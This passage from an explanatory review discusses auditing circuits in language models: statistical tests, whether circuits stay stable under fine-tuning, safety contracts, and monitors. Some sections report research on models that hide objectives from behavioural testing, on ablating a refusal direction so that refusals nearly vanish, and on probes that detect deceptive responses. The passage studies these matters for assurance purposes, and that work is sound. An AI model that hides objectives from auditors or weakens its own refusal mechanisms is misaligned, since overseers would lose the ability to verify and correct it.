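$$D = p\ln\frac{p}{\tau} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\tau}.$$

If the auditor accepts an error probability of $\alpha$, the test needs at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ trials on average, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true success rate from the threshold. With a 5 per cent error probability and a 90 per cent threshold, this minimum is about 180 trials if the true success rate is 95 per cent and about 5,200 if it is 91 per cent.

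Researchers usually measure success on a batch of prompts and compare it with the threshold. He et al. found that when the true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure still accepted the claim 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. This happens partly because picking the best of many candidate sets on the same prompts favours sets that scored well by chance. Readers of an audit report therefore need to know the number of prompts, the number of candidates and the distance from the threshold.

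In seven chat models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the researchers registered 223 existence claims in advance and established 220 of them, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Showing that no smaller set works took more interventions, about 1,000 to rule out every single head in a model and 100,000 to 300,000 to rule out every pair. A model with 576 heads has 165,600 pairs but almost 32 million sets of three, so testing larger sets soon becomes impractical. Even these results do not establish exclusivity, because they do not rule out a route through the MLPs or through a large group of heads that each contribute a little.

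The same method also applies to refusal, a safety behaviour. In five models that refused 65 to 91 per cent of harmful requests, removing one direction from the residual stream reduced refusals to at most 1.4 per cent. Certifying that such a direction exists took 120 to 200 interventions. An auditor can accept this as strong evidence that the direction influences refusal, but also has reason to want a frame condition, because any component that writes along the direction could weaken refusal.

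### What survives fine-tuning

A main attraction of contracts is that they make re-audits easy, and early evidence on fine-tuning was encouraging. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied a circuit that tracks which properties belong to which object in a text. A model fine-tuned on arithmetic used the same circuit as the base model, and did better because the circuit received richer information about position. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) continued training a model on a similar collection of web text, and its five induction heads stayed the same.

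Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, using mathematical tasks that the models did poorly before fine-tuning. The circuits' components stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed at two to three times the rate that the components did. This complicates the use of contracts, because an interface is mostly a list of connections.

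Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in anchoring, where an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls a model's answer towards it. Circuits for low and high numbers were nearly interchangeable within the same model. A base model and its instruction-tuned version had circuits in similar layers, but small circuits transferred less reliably between them.

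Some of this change may be noise. Both studies used the approximation EAP-IG, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier work in which EAP-IG circuits changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) relied on direct interventions instead. They studied models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". In three of five models, resetting eight heads to the outputs they produce without the hint restored the correct answer in 69 to 92 per cent of these cases. The heads predate instruction tuning, and copying their query and output weights from the base model into the tuned model made little difference.

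The behaviour was far less stable than the heads. Most base models already followed hints in plain text but rarely answered correctly in chat format, so there were few correct answers for a hint to change there. Fine-tuning one base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a hint, made it follow hints in chat format at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples.

A later stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of hints further. Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between the models from before and after this stage, in six layers below the heads that read the hint. The swap moved each model 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's level. A contract for the reading heads could therefore keep its guarantee through an update while its assumption fails, because upstream components have changed what reaches those heads.

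Retraining from scratch preserves even less. He and colleagues compared five models with the same design and training recipe but different random seeds. At a threshold of 95 per cent, some models needed two heads for the indirect-object task and others needed three. In one model, the number rose from two to three and returned to two during the second half of training.

Because the forward pass runs in order, some components don't need another audit after an update. If the embedding and the first ten blocks are unchanged, those blocks compute the same values on any text, and their contracts still hold. Later components need new checks even if their weights are the same. For the previous-token head in GPT-2 small's fifth block, an auditor could recompute the limit on what it writes from the head's weights, but would have to measure its attention again after any change to an earlier component.

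### What the auditing literature asks for

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, sets eight requirements that follow the order of the work:

- Domain experts define the safety property.
- Technical auditors find the relevant circuits and validate them.
- The explanation is translated into the experts' terms, with an estimate of how much it covers.
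- Auditors check that any correction lasts and has no side effects.

The paper concludes that current methods fail on two of the requirements: finding circuits automatically at scale, and translating them faithfully with measured coverage. Coverage is the closest of these requirements to exclusivity, but it is weaker, because an explanation that covers 95 per cent of a behaviour puts no limit on what the rest of the model does in the other 5 per cent.

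Other proposals concern how researchers report their evidence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. They want authors to list those assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it failed. Lan and colleagues recommend that auditors rerun a method on a random model, to see whether it finds circuits where there are none, and report failures as well as successes. They also propose a system that records the experiments and other claims on which each claim depends. A contract audit would need such a record, because one failed guarantee can invalidate the assumptions of many later components.

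Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, sort claims by whether behavioural tests can support them. These tests can show that a model has a capability, but not that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same test record as a model without one.

For a claim such as "the model reliably refuses requests of this kind", they propose that an independent laboratory reproduce three kinds of evidence:

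- a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the relevant property from the residual stream;
- a patching experiment that identifies components whose removal weakens the behaviour;
- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training.

The laboratory would publish the result even if it failed to reproduce the evidence. All three kinds of evidence concern whether a circuit exists and has influence, and none establishes a limit on what the other components do. The comparison could also lead to a genuine circuit being rejected, because the heads that follow hints existed before instruction tuning, and the same could be true of heads that a model uses to refuse.

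Safety engineers have long had to decide what evidence they can reuse when a system changes. Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, use the example of software that estimates the fuel level in heavy vehicles. If developers recompile a component for a new processor, they can keep the test plan but must run the tests again, even though the source code is the same. Fine-tuning calls for at least as much caution, so an auditor can reuse the prompts, thresholds and analysis code after a model is fine-tuned, but not the results.

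Graydon and Bate also warn that no list of assumptions is complete, so engineers have to analyse each new system for hazards even when every stated assumption holds. They add two fields to each contract, one for the confidence that the evidence supports and one for whether the contract is still likely to change. In the contract for the previous-token head, the limit on the write would have high confidence, and the clause on attention would have a statistical confidence that is valid only until the next update. One of their sample contracts is a frame condition, which requires that the component write to a region of memory only as its interface allows. A tool can verify this from a program's source code, but an auditor of a transformer gets only the limited version that a head's output matrix provides.

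### Combining assertions about circuits

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes machine-readable safety assertions that software combines automatically. Each assertion contains a property, a measured value, the test conditions and a fingerprint of the exact file tested. The paper gives the absence of deceptive circuits as an example of a property, but its rules and its case study of a document-retrieving chatbot concern datasets, whole models and tools.

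The accuracy of a merged dataset is the average of its parts' accuracies, weighted by size. If 8,000 documents are 95 per cent accurate and 2,000 are 80 per cent accurate, the merged set is 92 per cent accurate. This works because adding one document does not change whether another is true.

Zhao suggests taking the lower of two voting models' robustness scores as a conservative value for the pair, but this can overstate the pair's robustness even when the models are separate. For scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the rule gives 0.6. If the first model fails on 20 inputs in a hundred and the second fails on 40 different ones, they agree on the right answer for only 40. The pair would then score 0.4 if every tie went to the wrong answer.

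Inside one model, the corresponding rule for circuits would also be unsound. Suppose a component triggers a harmful action when its reading of the stream exceeds 1, and each of two circuits can raise that reading by at most 0.6. An auditor who tests the circuits one at a time will find both harmless, but together they can raise the reading by 1.2. A sound rule has to add up the limits on each contribution, as the contract for a single neuron does, instead of combining verdicts. It also has to include every component that can write along the relevant direction, even those that belong to no known circuit.

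Other parts of the framework suit circuits better. Because the fingerprint ties an assertion to one file, a claim about a base model does not automatically apply to its fine-tuned version. Zhao also lets a property change type during training. For example, a dataset may be free of personal information, but the model trained on it gets a measured score for how well it resists attempts to extract its training data. Auditors could treat a proved limit on a component as a quantity to measure again after fine-tuning. The system saves work by rechecking only what depends on a change. In a transformer, however, a change in the first block affects every later component, so selective rechecking would save almost no work after such a change.

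### Contracts at the model's outer boundary

An auditor can instead place contracts where a model already has a narrow interface, such as its inputs, its outputs and its calls to other software. In *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, Schuler plans contracts for the points where conventional software uses a learned component's output. Each contract would specify the permitted data and the rules for using it. A monitor would check every output while the system runs, trigger a fallback if a rule is broken, and keep a record for later audits. The work is a proposed doctoral project and has no results yet.

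If an assistant can send email only through one program, that program could enforce a contract that no message goes to an address outside an approved list, whatever the model outputs. Because the program does the enforcing, the guarantee requires no assumptions about any head or MLP. It also holds after the model is fine-tuned or replaced, as long as the program stays secure and the model has no other way to send messages.

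The guarantee covers only what the program can check, so a message to an approved address can still contain a lie. Schuler points out that a new model can produce outputs in the same format but make different errors, which a format check would miss. According to Seth and Sankarapu, controls around a model limit risk as long as the controls hold, while evidence about its internals limits risk as long as the model has the stated property. A contract on a model's email program cannot show compliance with a law that requires the model to have no hidden objective.

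### Finding a hidden objective

Audits of a model's internals can also succeed without component contracts. In 2025 Anthropic ran a blind exercise in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. According to Seth and Sankarapu, teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. Access to the data, rather than the tools, may explain part of the difference.

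The teams only had to show that a hidden objective existed. Once a team has found one and confirmed it with further tests, it does not matter how many other components share the stream. If the teams had found nothing, the same work would have been weak evidence that there was nothing to find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists verifying that a harmful mechanism is absent as an open question. Readers can act on a report that a hidden objective was found, but they should treat "we found no hidden objective" as a statement about how thoroughly the auditors searched.

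### Complete accounts and useful parts

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to understand. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defends the ambitious goal of finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, in the hope that deeper understanding will hold up better when models change. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind prefers to work on practical problems in real models and accept partial understanding if it passes empirical tests. Seth and Sankarapu describe a wider shift towards this pragmatic view, partly because sparse autoencoders often did worse than simple probes on practical tasks.

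Partial understanding can be enough for a monitor. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses in test scenarios and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, only about one in eleven flagged responses would be deceptive, but someone could review them without knowing the circuits that produced them. The probe could not support a claim that the model never deceives.

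Exclusivity requires something closer to Gao's goal, though an auditor can limit a component's effect without explaining it. The evidence on fine-tuning only partly supports that goal, because a circuit's components often persist while their connections and inputs change.

Somani takes a position between the two, making exact claims about a short list of inputs and rebuilding the model where the original cannot support those claims.
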